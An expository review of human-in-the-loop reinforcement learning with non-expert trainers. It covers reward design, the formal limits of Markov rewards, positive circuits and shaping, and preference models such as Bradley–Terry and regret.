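# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning with non-expert trainers

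## Training an agent without writing its reward function

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, the agent, using feedback from a person, the trainer, who watches it act. The trainer may praise or criticise what the agent has just done, or pick the better of two behaviours. This feedback takes the place of a reward function, a rule that a programmer normally writes to give the agent a number for each step. Researchers have worked on the idea since about 2000, and its best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) recount in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that ChatGPT's developers used human feedback to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how people would score behaviour, and then used its predictions as the reward.

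Much of the interest comes from the claim that people who could not write a reward function can still teach an agent complex behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) begins with the need for agents that can learn such behaviour from non-expert users. The claim is harder to assess than it looks, because the agent receives the trainer's intention only as a number. How that number affects the agent depends on how ordinary reinforcement learning works.

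### What a reward function does

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the learning problem as an exchange of three signals. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they define the return from step $t$ as

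$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At 0 only the present step counts.

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a goal in the top right. The state is the square the agent stands on, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Every step earns −1, except the step onto the goal, which earns +1. This is a version of the reward function that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) give as the simplest case in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. The shortest route takes four moves and earns −1, −1, −1, +1. With γ = 1, its return is −2, and a route with two wasted moves returns −4. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −1.98 and −3.50. In both cases the agent does best by going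 straight to the goal. With γ = 0, however, every move from the starting corner is worth −1, and the agent has no reason to prefer one move over another until it stands next to the goal.

Small changes to the reward rule can make it fail to capture what the designer intended. Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping. On the small grid, the same rule gives a return of 1 to both the four-move route and a forty-move route, so it doesn't favor the speed the designer wanted. A discount factor of 0.9 fixes this by changing the returns to about 0.73 and 0.02. Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding an agent for the means instead of the end, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

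Reward functions are harder to write for real tasks, because the designer has to foresee obstacles and trade one goal off against another. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe the usual practice as repeatedly testing and revising the function until it seems acceptable. They cite an agent in a boat race that learned to hit targets along the track because that earned more reward than heading for the finish.

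Another quantity that matters for human feedback is the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average from the same state. Suppose the agent stands beside the goal. Half the time it steps onto the goal (+1), and half the time it bumps into the wall and stays put (−1). With γ = 1, its average return from that square is 0, so stepping onto the goal has an advantage of +1. Once the agent steps onto the goal every time, its average return is 1, and the advantage of that move falls to 0 even though its reward is still +1.

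### A trainer in place of the function

Arumugam and colleagues define human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning as reinforcement learning in which a human trainer's feedback replaces the programmed reward, while states, actions and policy stay the same. At each step the agent receives +1, −1, or 0 if the trainer gives no feedback. It has no access to any "true" reward, even if someone could write one down. They take the term from Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), who wrote about machine learning in general in *Power to the People* and complained that its potential users, often experts in the application, had little part in building it.

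Some authors use the term much more widely. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that all reinforcement learning has a human in the loop, since a person has to choose the problem, define the reward and decide when to deploy the result. That is true, but only the narrower definition distinguishes giving feedback from writing a reward function, because the wider one also counts the programmer who writes the function as in the loop.

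Trainers can give several kinds of input, which require different abilities. Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of what the agent has just done, usually recorded as a number. For example, the trainer presses a "good" button when the agent on the grid moves towards the goal. In a preference comparison, the trainer watches two pieces of behaviour and chooses the better one. In a demonstration, the trainer steers the agent to the goal herself, and the learning algorithm infers a policy or a reward function from the recording. Arumugam and colleagues treat learning from demonstration as a separate, complementary field. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) adds advice, where the trainer tells the agent what to do in a given situation. A demonstrator must be able to perform the task and an adviser must be able to put it into words, while a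 trainer who gives evaluations or comparisons only has to judge behaviour. *CueLearner* (2025) repeats the common view that people find comparisons easier than absolute scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which is often cited for this view, found comparisons easier only in some domains.

### The case for non-expert trainers

The simplest argument is that it would let people who cannot program train agents. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, pointed out that people transferred knowledge to learning agents almost entirely through a programming language, which is slow and which only a small, technically trained part of the population can use. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, thought that if robots are to matter much in ordinary lives, people who cannot program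 must be able to specify and customise what the robots do. Writing a good reward function also takes more than programming skill, since the code that produced the forty-move route on the grid had no errors.

A second argument holds even for people who can program. Many people can recognise good behaviour that they could neither describe nor perform. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how. Demonstration also fails when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Knox and Stone add that a trainer will sometimes know the agent did badly without knowing why. Such a trainer can't give advice but can still label the behaviour bad. They assert that judging takes less expertise than advising or demonstrating, a claim Knox and colleagues repeated a year later.

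In the experiment in *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each played two games of a bowling video game and later spent 15 minutes training an agent to play it, using only criticism. All nine agents matched or beat their trainer's own average score. But the experiment was small, and the benchmark was low because nobody gets very good in two games. Bowling is also unusually easy to judge, since the trainer can see whether the pins fall.

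People have used little more than simple positive and negative signals to train animals to guide the blind, find mines at sea and detect cancer. MacGlashan and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that such signals can teach complex behaviour, but they concede that traditional reinforcement-learning algorithms have largely failed to benefit from the strategies expert animal trainers use.

 The proof therefore covers skilled teachers working with animals, and the claim at issue concerns unskilled teachers working with software.

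The last argument is that users want to choose the agent's behaviour themselves. Knox and Stone hold that behaviour is correct only if the trainer deems it so, whatever the environment. A trainer could therefore teach an agent to lose at Tetris if she wanted, and no programmer could have written her reward function in advance. On this view she cannot be wrong about the goal, though she can be wrong about how to reach it. Knox and colleagues expect the agent's performance on an objective measure to be limited by the information its teacher provides.

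Papers in this field often give speed as a further reason, because a robotic car cannot make a thousand attempts at learning mountain roads and human feedback may reduce the number it needs. This reason applies equally to expert trainers.

### From single actions to whole outcomes

Most of these reasons already applied to Cobot, an early software character in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. From May 2000, Cobot could raise topics, introduce users to each other or start word games unprompted. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) expected that hand-written rules for when each action was welcome would be inaccurate and become outdated as tastes changed. They instead gave users "reward" and "punish" verbs, and also counted playful verbs that users already had, such as "hug" and "spank", at a lower weight.

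In TAMER (2008), the trainer's judgement alone defines the task. The agent fits a model of the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not sum predictions over future steps, because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already consider an action's long-term consequences. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. They fitted a reward model to these choices and used its output as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

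Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this approach into a research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that a learning system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people want to solve, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. If the second assumption holds, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be no easier than finding it. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

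The claim that evaluating is easier referred to judging single actions in 2008 and to judging outcomes in 2018. Any learner faces the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier actions led to a result. Knox and colleagues conjecture that a human trainer largely removes this problem, because someone who criticises a move in checkers knows it will end badly, even if no piece is lost immediately. Leike and colleagues object that such feedback, like demonstrations, requires the user to know roughly optimal behaviour already. In their scheme, the user judges outcomes and the agent uses reinforcement learning to work out which actions produced them. Someone who has never played checkers can see who won, but can't tell whether the tenth move was a mistake. The case for non-expert trainers is therefore much stronger when they judge outcomes than when they judge single actions,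 as they did in much of the early work.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) repeats the argument that human preferences can convey hard-to-formalise objectives without precise reward engineering or laborious demonstrations.

### Four claims in one

"Non-experts can teach complex behaviour" bundles together at least four claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

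1. The trainer can judge the behaviour. This depends on what she sees (a move, a clip, a finished result) and on how much of the quality is visible in it. She may also need to judge whether her training is working. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell that their feedback improved the policy.

2. The learning algorithm interprets the judgement as the trainer meant it. A +1 might mean "add one to the return", "that was the right action" or "that was better than you usually do", and the third is close to an advantage. These call for different updates to the policy. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the problem wider still: feedback can concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and a system should not treat these as interchangeable.

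3. What the agent learns carries over to new situations. Knox and Stone expect the agent to go on performing the task after the trainer leaves. On the grid, though, a trainer's praise fits both "go right, then up" and "go to the goal", and the two come apart only when somebody moves the goal. Leike and colleagues make their hopes conditional on a reward model that generalises correctly, and they acknowledge that machine learning does poorly outside the range of its training data.

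4. The trainer needs no knowledge of the learner. Christiano and colleagues report success with raters who did not understand the algorithm. Cobot shows how ignorance can hurt. It credited every reward to its latest unprompted action, but it also answered when users spoke to it, and users who did not know the difference sometimes rewarded an answer. Isbell and colleagues had to count those rewards as noise.

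Few experiments test all four. Researchers often replace the trainer with a program that answers from a known reward function, as Christiano and colleagues did for comparison with their human raters. Such a program judges perfectly by construction, so a good result doesn't show whether people can judge.

### Three senses of "expert"

A person can be an expert in the task, in reinforcement learning, or in teaching agents. A pilot knows how to fly. A reinforcement-learning researcher knows what a discount factor does and how reward functions go wrong. Someone who has trained many agents may know neither subject well, but has learned when to praise, when to stop and how to tell what the agent has picked up. Here, a non-expert trainer is someone who doesn't know reinforcement learning, though she may know the task very well. Knox and Stone had such trainers in mind in 2009, when they wanted anyone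 with task knowledge to be able to teach an agent, whatever their expertise in programming and AI.

Other authors classify trainers differently. Taylor separates subject-matter experts, laypeople and machine-learning specialists, and matches the type of input to the person. For example, a pilot can demonstrate flying, while a layperson can offer praise, criticism or preferences. Retzlaff and colleagues use a similar division, but list only domain experts and reinforcement-learning experts, not laypeople, as users at the stage when the agent learns. Neither scheme accounts for skill in teaching agents. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes pooling input from several non-expert trainers because expert feedback is scarce. It treats the difficulty with non-experts as their varying reliability, which is separate from whether they know any reinforcement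 learning.

Skill in teaching is also the kind of expertise that experimenters most easily give trainers by accident. The trainers in *Deep TAMER* had a ten-minute practice session in which they could ask the experimenter questions. For the Tetris experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone had instructions to be read aloud for participants from outside computer science, and allowed about ten minutes of practice before a training session of about fifteen minutes.

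## Formal results on what a scalar reward can encode

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives at each step (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). If the hypothesis is true, a perfect trainer could teach any goal, and failures come from human error or the learning algorithm; otherwise, there are goals that even a perfect trainer could not teach. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal and on how much of the past can affect the reward.

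### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to the agent only through a reward function. They consider Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state, and on nothing earlier. They define a task in three ways:

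- A set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest return and all others earn less.
- A ranking of policies, which may be partial. The designer might name some great policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and leave the rest unranked.
- A ranking of trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions. This lets the designer accept either reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or reaching a halfway point within twenty.

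For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. A version of their simplest example needs only two states. Suppose a robot alternates between rooms A and B whatever it does, and each room has a left and a right switch. The trainer wants it to use different switches in the two rooms and doesn't care which goes where. If the chosen switch earns $a$ in room A and $b$ in room B, the return from room A is

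$$a + \gamma b + \gamma^2 a + \gamma^3 b + \cdots = \frac{a + \gamma b}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

A policy's return is one amount for the switch it uses in A plus another for the switch it uses in B. The two acceptable policies, left-right and right-left, together use each of the four switches once. So do the two unacceptable ones, left-left and right-right. The returns in each pair therefore add up to the same total, whatever the rewards are, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

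The trainer could avoid this problem by settling on left in A and right in B, then giving a reward of +1 for those choices and −1 for anything else. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives this construction for any single policy that fixes one action per state. It requires whoever supplies the reward to already know the right action in every state. The problem remains when the trainer wants to leave the choice open, as in Abel and colleagues' other example, "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions would do.

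To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that one could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. This shows that the two-room example isn't an isolated case, but it doesn't estimate how often a real trainer would run into the limit, because people don't choose their goals at random.

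They also give an efficient procedure that expresses the task as inequalities between returns, then solves them to find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. The procedure requires a full model of the environment and a complete statement of the task, and it works only if any number can be a reward. When rewards must come from a finite list, which is closer to a trainer's "good" and "bad" buttons, they prove that a variant of the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

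### Which goals have a reward function

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies, treating a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of an agent's observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward function can reproduce such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions, provided the discount factor may vary from step to step. The revised paper comes with a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and each rules out something a trainer might want.

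Completeness requires a trainer to rank any two options or call them equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this rules out goals a person finds incomparable. Transitivity forbids preferences that go in a circle. One careful person may satisfy it, but a group can violate it even if each member satisfies it. Suppose three trainers rank three clips, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By two votes to one, they prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A scalar reward that matched these preferences would have to be higher for X than for Y, higher for Y than for Z, and higher for Z than for X, which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this argument to show that no scalar reward can fit such pooled preferences, however finely the reward model distinguishes the options.

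The independence axiom requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. Limits on average risk violate it. Suppose a courier robot can have a careful day, with 10 parcels delivered and none broken, or a hurried day, with 20 delivered and 2 broken. Its owner wants as many deliveries as possible with at most one breakage a day on average. She prefers always being careful to always hurrying, because always hurrying exceeds her limit. She would most like the robot to choose by coin toss each morning, which averages 15 deliveries and one breakage. The expected return of the coin toss is always halfway between those of the other two options, so no reward function can rank it above both. If each delivery earns a reward of 1, the robot should always hurry when the penalty for a breakage is below 5 and always be careful when it is above 5.

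Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, generalise the point. When a person has several objectives, a single reward can reproduce her ranking of policies only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes limits like the courier's, judging a policy by its worst-scoring objective, and putting safety first with speed only as a tie-breaker. The safety-first ranking also violates the fourth axiom, continuity. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals' drives resemble the courier's limit, because an animal has to keep its bodily variables within survivable bounds before anything else matters.

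How much these results matter depends on what counts as capturing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. They accept that a suitable reward function always exists if the designer only wants one fixed, deterministic policy to come out best. But they argue that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the mediocre ones correctly. That seems right for human trainers, who spend most of a session judging an agent that is still bad at the task.

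Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point. If the agent is in a particular building, a designer could list the places with no way back and penalise entering them. But no single ordinary reward function expresses the instruction for every building, because the reward depends on what the agent does rather than what it could do.

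A scalar reward also generally cannot express risk aversion. Someone might reasonably prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a function to the total reward that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories identically, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Changing the reward function therefore cannot reproduce the economists' curve. A designer can sometimes get around this in a particular environment, but she needs detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward may not work elsewhere.

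Bowling and colleagues give an example of a goal that a Markov reward cannot encode. An agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximize the average total minus three times the variance. Always adding 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, which score 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Adding the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. This better policy has to remember the first number, which is not part of the state, whereas a Markov reward always has a best policy that depends only on the state.

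The fifth condition, which is Bowling and colleagues' own, makes this restriction precise. The value $u$ of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ must have the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

An early step can add reward and reduce the weight of what follows, but it can't reverse which continuation is better. The two-room task breaks this rule, because the right switch in room B is good after the left switch in room A and bad after the right one. The problem goes away if the state includes the last switch used, as it does in the gambling example if the state includes the first payment.

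### The patrol task

A lack of memory can also make an agent fail at an ordinary task. Arumugam and colleagues wanted an agent in the video game Minecraft to keep walking clockwise around the edge of a ten-by-ten room. They say that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, given positive rewards at the corners and negative rewards for crossing the middle, would only learn to stay at one corner. They did not train such an agent, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

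Suppose each step spent in a corner earns +1, each step in the interior earns −1, and the squares along the walls earn 0. The edge has 36 squares, with a corner every nine. With γ = 0.99, an agent that turns on the spot in a corner has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that patrols earns +1 only every ninth step, for a return of about 11.6. Rewarding only arrival at a corner doesn't help much, because the agent can step out and back in, earning +1 every second step for a return of about 50.

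The fix is to add the last corner visited to the state and give +1 only when the agent reaches the next corner clockwise. The agent now earns nothing for loitering or for stepping out and back, while patrolling returns about 10.7. The number of states grows from 100 to 400, which a computer can easily handle.

This is a considerable burden for a trainer, because someone has to notice that the agent has no memory, work out that it needs to remember the last corner, and change the program. A trainer with two buttons can do none of this. She can stop praising an agent that stands still, since she remembers where it has been. But a reward model that takes only the current square as input then receives +1 for some visits to a corner and 0 for others, and learns a value in between. As long as this value is above zero, the agent still does better by loitering. If she punishes the loitering until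 the value falls below zero, the agent learns to avoid corners. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that many methods for learning rewards, including that of Christiano and colleagues, make the same assumption by scoring one transition at a time.

Another repair, which needs no memory, is to reward moves instead of places. Walking clockwise is a fixed rule for each square on the edge, so a reward of +1 for each clockwise step and −1 for any other move would encode the task, although Arumugam and colleagues call it non-Markovian. Their agent learned to patrol from human feedback with a policy that used only what it currently saw. The loitering comes from rewarding places. A trainer can avoid it by judging every step, but then she can't simply say which places the agent should visit.

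### Positive circuits

Loitering in the corner is a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) identifies these loops as a particular danger in tasks that end at a goal, because the agent receives no more praise once it reaches the goal.

Suppose a loop earns an average of $r$ per step. An agent that repeats it forever has a return of about

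$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \cdots = \frac{r}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $r$ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the next step would instead take the agent to the goal for a one-off reward $G$, looping is better whenever $r/(1-\gamma) > G$, which is the same as

$$\gamma > 1 - \frac{r}{G}$$

With a goal reward of 10, looping has a higher return than finishing the task when γ is above 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the loop's return is only 5, so the agent finishes the task. Increasing the goal reward to 100 raises the threshold to 0.995, but at γ = 1 the loop's return is infinite and no goal reward is large enough. If the trainer marks success with a single press worth +1, looping has the higher return for any γ above 0.5.

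A trainer can easily create such a loop even if she understands the task and rewards only good moves. Suppose she gives +1 whenever the agent moves closer to the goal and stays silent when it moves away. Stepping forward and back then earns an average of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, the agent does best by walking up to the goal and pacing in front of it. A better learning algorithm won't fix this, because the agent maximises its return by never reaching the goal. In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, most trainers created at least one positive circuit.

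One fix is to set γ to 0, so that the agent ignores future praise. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the reward can then convey which action to take but not the wider goal, so the trainer has to micromanage. The other fix is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal and let it keep collecting reward. Walking to the goal is then a loop too, and in the example it earns at least +1 per step, more than the 0.5 per step from pacing.

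### Praise for progress and potential-based shaping

Reinforcement-learning researchers had the same problem with rewards they wrote themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of that name.

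The 1999 paper, by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives a way to add such encouragement safely. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any trajectory, the discounted sum of these extras is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

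Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the task ends at a goal, the goal's potential must be 0. The extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent started, so they cannot change which policy is best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Praise for progress with no penalty for retreat cannot fit this formula. If γ = 1 and moving from a square, Far, to its neighbour, Near, earns +1, then Φ(Near) − Φ(Far) = 1. The move back must therefore earn −1, but the trainer gives 0. With γ below 1, two squares on their own can satisfy the formula, but three in a row cannot. At γ = 0.99, the middle square would need a potential of about −49.75 for the first pair and about −50.25 for the second.

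If the trainer gives −1 for each step back, the reward for pacing alternates between +1 and −1. Its return at γ = 0.99 falls from about 50 to about 0.5, well below a goal reward of 10. These rewards still don't fit the formula exactly, but the remaining error is small. The trainer must penalize every retreat, however, including slow drift backward, which is harder to notice than a step forward.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping also assumes that a task reward already exists, a limit that matters more for trainers than for programmers. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning has no such reward, so feedback that fitted the formula perfectly would give every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent would have no reason to go to the goal. The trainer therefore has to define the task by departing from the formula somewhere, for example with a bonus at the goal.

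### Richer specifications

One way around these limits is to give the agent something more expressive than a Markov reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes one option. A reward machine is a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them, and the current stage determines which reward function applies. The patrol needs four stages, one for each "last corner visited", which is the earlier repair in a standard form. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) includes a very similar task, patrolling four locations in order without breaking any decorations, and reports that agents learned faster when they had the machine's structure.

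Another option is linear temporal logic, which states a task as a formula using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The agent tries to make the formula true. "Always eventually at corner A" means that however long the agent has been running, it will visit corner A again. Four such clauses, one per corner, rule out loitering, but fixing the order of visits takes a longer formula.

These languages close only some of the gaps. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and argue that none is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so the four clauses above score a slow patrol as highly as a brisk one. A reward machine still adds up expected rewards, so it still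 cannot express the goal of the courier's owner. For goals like hers, Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms that handle several objectives or risk directly, but someone must state the objectives and the rule for combining them.

Non-expert trainers cannot be expected to write any of these specifications unaided. Reversing two words in the patrol formula gives "eventually always at corner A", which an agent satisfies by going to corner A and staying there forever. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how researchers and learners understand temporal logic, using three written surveys and one round in which people thought aloud, and found several misconceptions. Writing a reward machine also takes the same insight as the patrol repair, because someone must decide which events count and what the agent should remember.

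Software may be able to supply some of that insight. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to infer the reward machine from recorded sequences of states, without information about which squares matter. Its test tasks include patrolling four locations on a grid of only sixteen squares. If a person's demonstrations could provide the recordings, she would need no logic or programming, but she would have to be able to perform the patrol herself.

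## Formal results on inferring intent from feedback

Even when a suitable reward function exists, the learning algorithm has to infer it from the trainer's feedback, such as a button press or a choice between clips. This requires a model of feedback, an assumption about how a person with a given goal would respond to a given behaviour. No algorithm can avoid such an assumption, because a button press has no meaning for the agent without one.

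### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual model for preference comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that every clip has a hidden score and that the trainer usually, but not always, picks the clip with the higher score. If clips A and B have scores $G(A)$ and $G(B)$, she picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

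If the two options have equal scores, the trainer picks A half the time. She picks A 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher, and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to estimate score differences from choices. If trainers pick A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

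The model requires the odds to multiply, and people's choices may not follow that rule. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 each time, so A should beat C at 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the odds have this structure. If people actually pick A over C only 60% of the time, no scores fit. Training then finds the closest fit, using weights that depend on how often each pair appears in the data. The result depends partly on which clips the experimenter chose to show, and collecting more answers to the same questions won't change that.

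### Summed reward or regret

The formula leaves open what the score measures. Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, take it to be the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

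$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{sum of rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the highest return available from a state. The trainer tends to pick the clip with the lower regret, and minus the regret takes the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor four steps from its goal, and every step earns −1 with no discounting. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward reading predicts that the trainer picks each clip half the time. The best return from the start is −4. The forward clip ends two steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The backward clip ends six steps away, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret reading therefore predicts that the trainer picks the forward clip 98%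 of the time, which is surely closer to what people do.

The readings can also predict opposite preferences between two clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but the second has the lower regret.

A learner that is wrong about how the trainer judges behavior can misinterpret good feedback. In the corridor, a step forward has a regret of 0 and a step back has a regret of 2. If the trainer judges by regret but the learner assumes she judges by summed reward, it will conclude that a forward step earns 2 more than a backward one. Rewards of 0 and −2 fit her choices, and so do +3 and +1. The first pair sends the agent to the goal, but the second creates a positive circuit, since pacing back and forth earns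 an average of 2 per step forever. With γ = 0, either pair sends the agent forward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error, in which the learner treats an action's advantage under the best policy as the action's reward.

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited feedback would determine it closely enough to settle which policies are best. Even feedback from a trainer who compares clips by their summed reward may not make it identifiable. If every step earned +1 instead of −1, the sums of two equally long clips would rise by the same amount, so the trainer would make the same choices, but the agent's best policy would change from reaching the goal to avoiding it forever. Knox and colleagues prove that feedback based on regret doesn't have this problem.

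They also taught 50 people the rewards of a delivery game and tested both readings on the 1,812 choices those people made. The regret reading predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for sums and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the typical probability given to a person's actual choice was about 57% for regret, 54% for sums and 50% for guessing, so neither reading predicted individual choices well.

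The regret reading is more demanding for the trainer, who has to recognise the best available behaviour when she sees it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic for people with less expertise. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch by trying to bring people's choices closer to the model the learner assumes.

### Separating goals from errors

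Both readings treat a trainer's errors as random slips, which are most likely when two clips are almost equally good. But people also make systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an algorithm cannot separate a person's errors from their goals using behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour $p(R)$. An observer sees only $p(R)$. The paper considers ordinary actions, but pressing a feedback button is an action too. If a trainer praises the agent whenever it turns away from the goal, she may want it to wander and be judging it correctly, she may want it to reach the goal but misread the screen every time, or she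 may want nothing in particular and be pressing from habit. All three explanations predict the same presses, so observing more presses can't show which is right.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so this measure can't be used to distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite. An explanation in which the trainer wants nothing and presses the feedback buttons as recorded is about as short as any can be, because every explanation has to reproduce the presses. A realistic explanation would be longer because it would also have to describe her biases in detail. This last claim is a conjecture, which they support with arguments,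 and they concede that the whole result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language.

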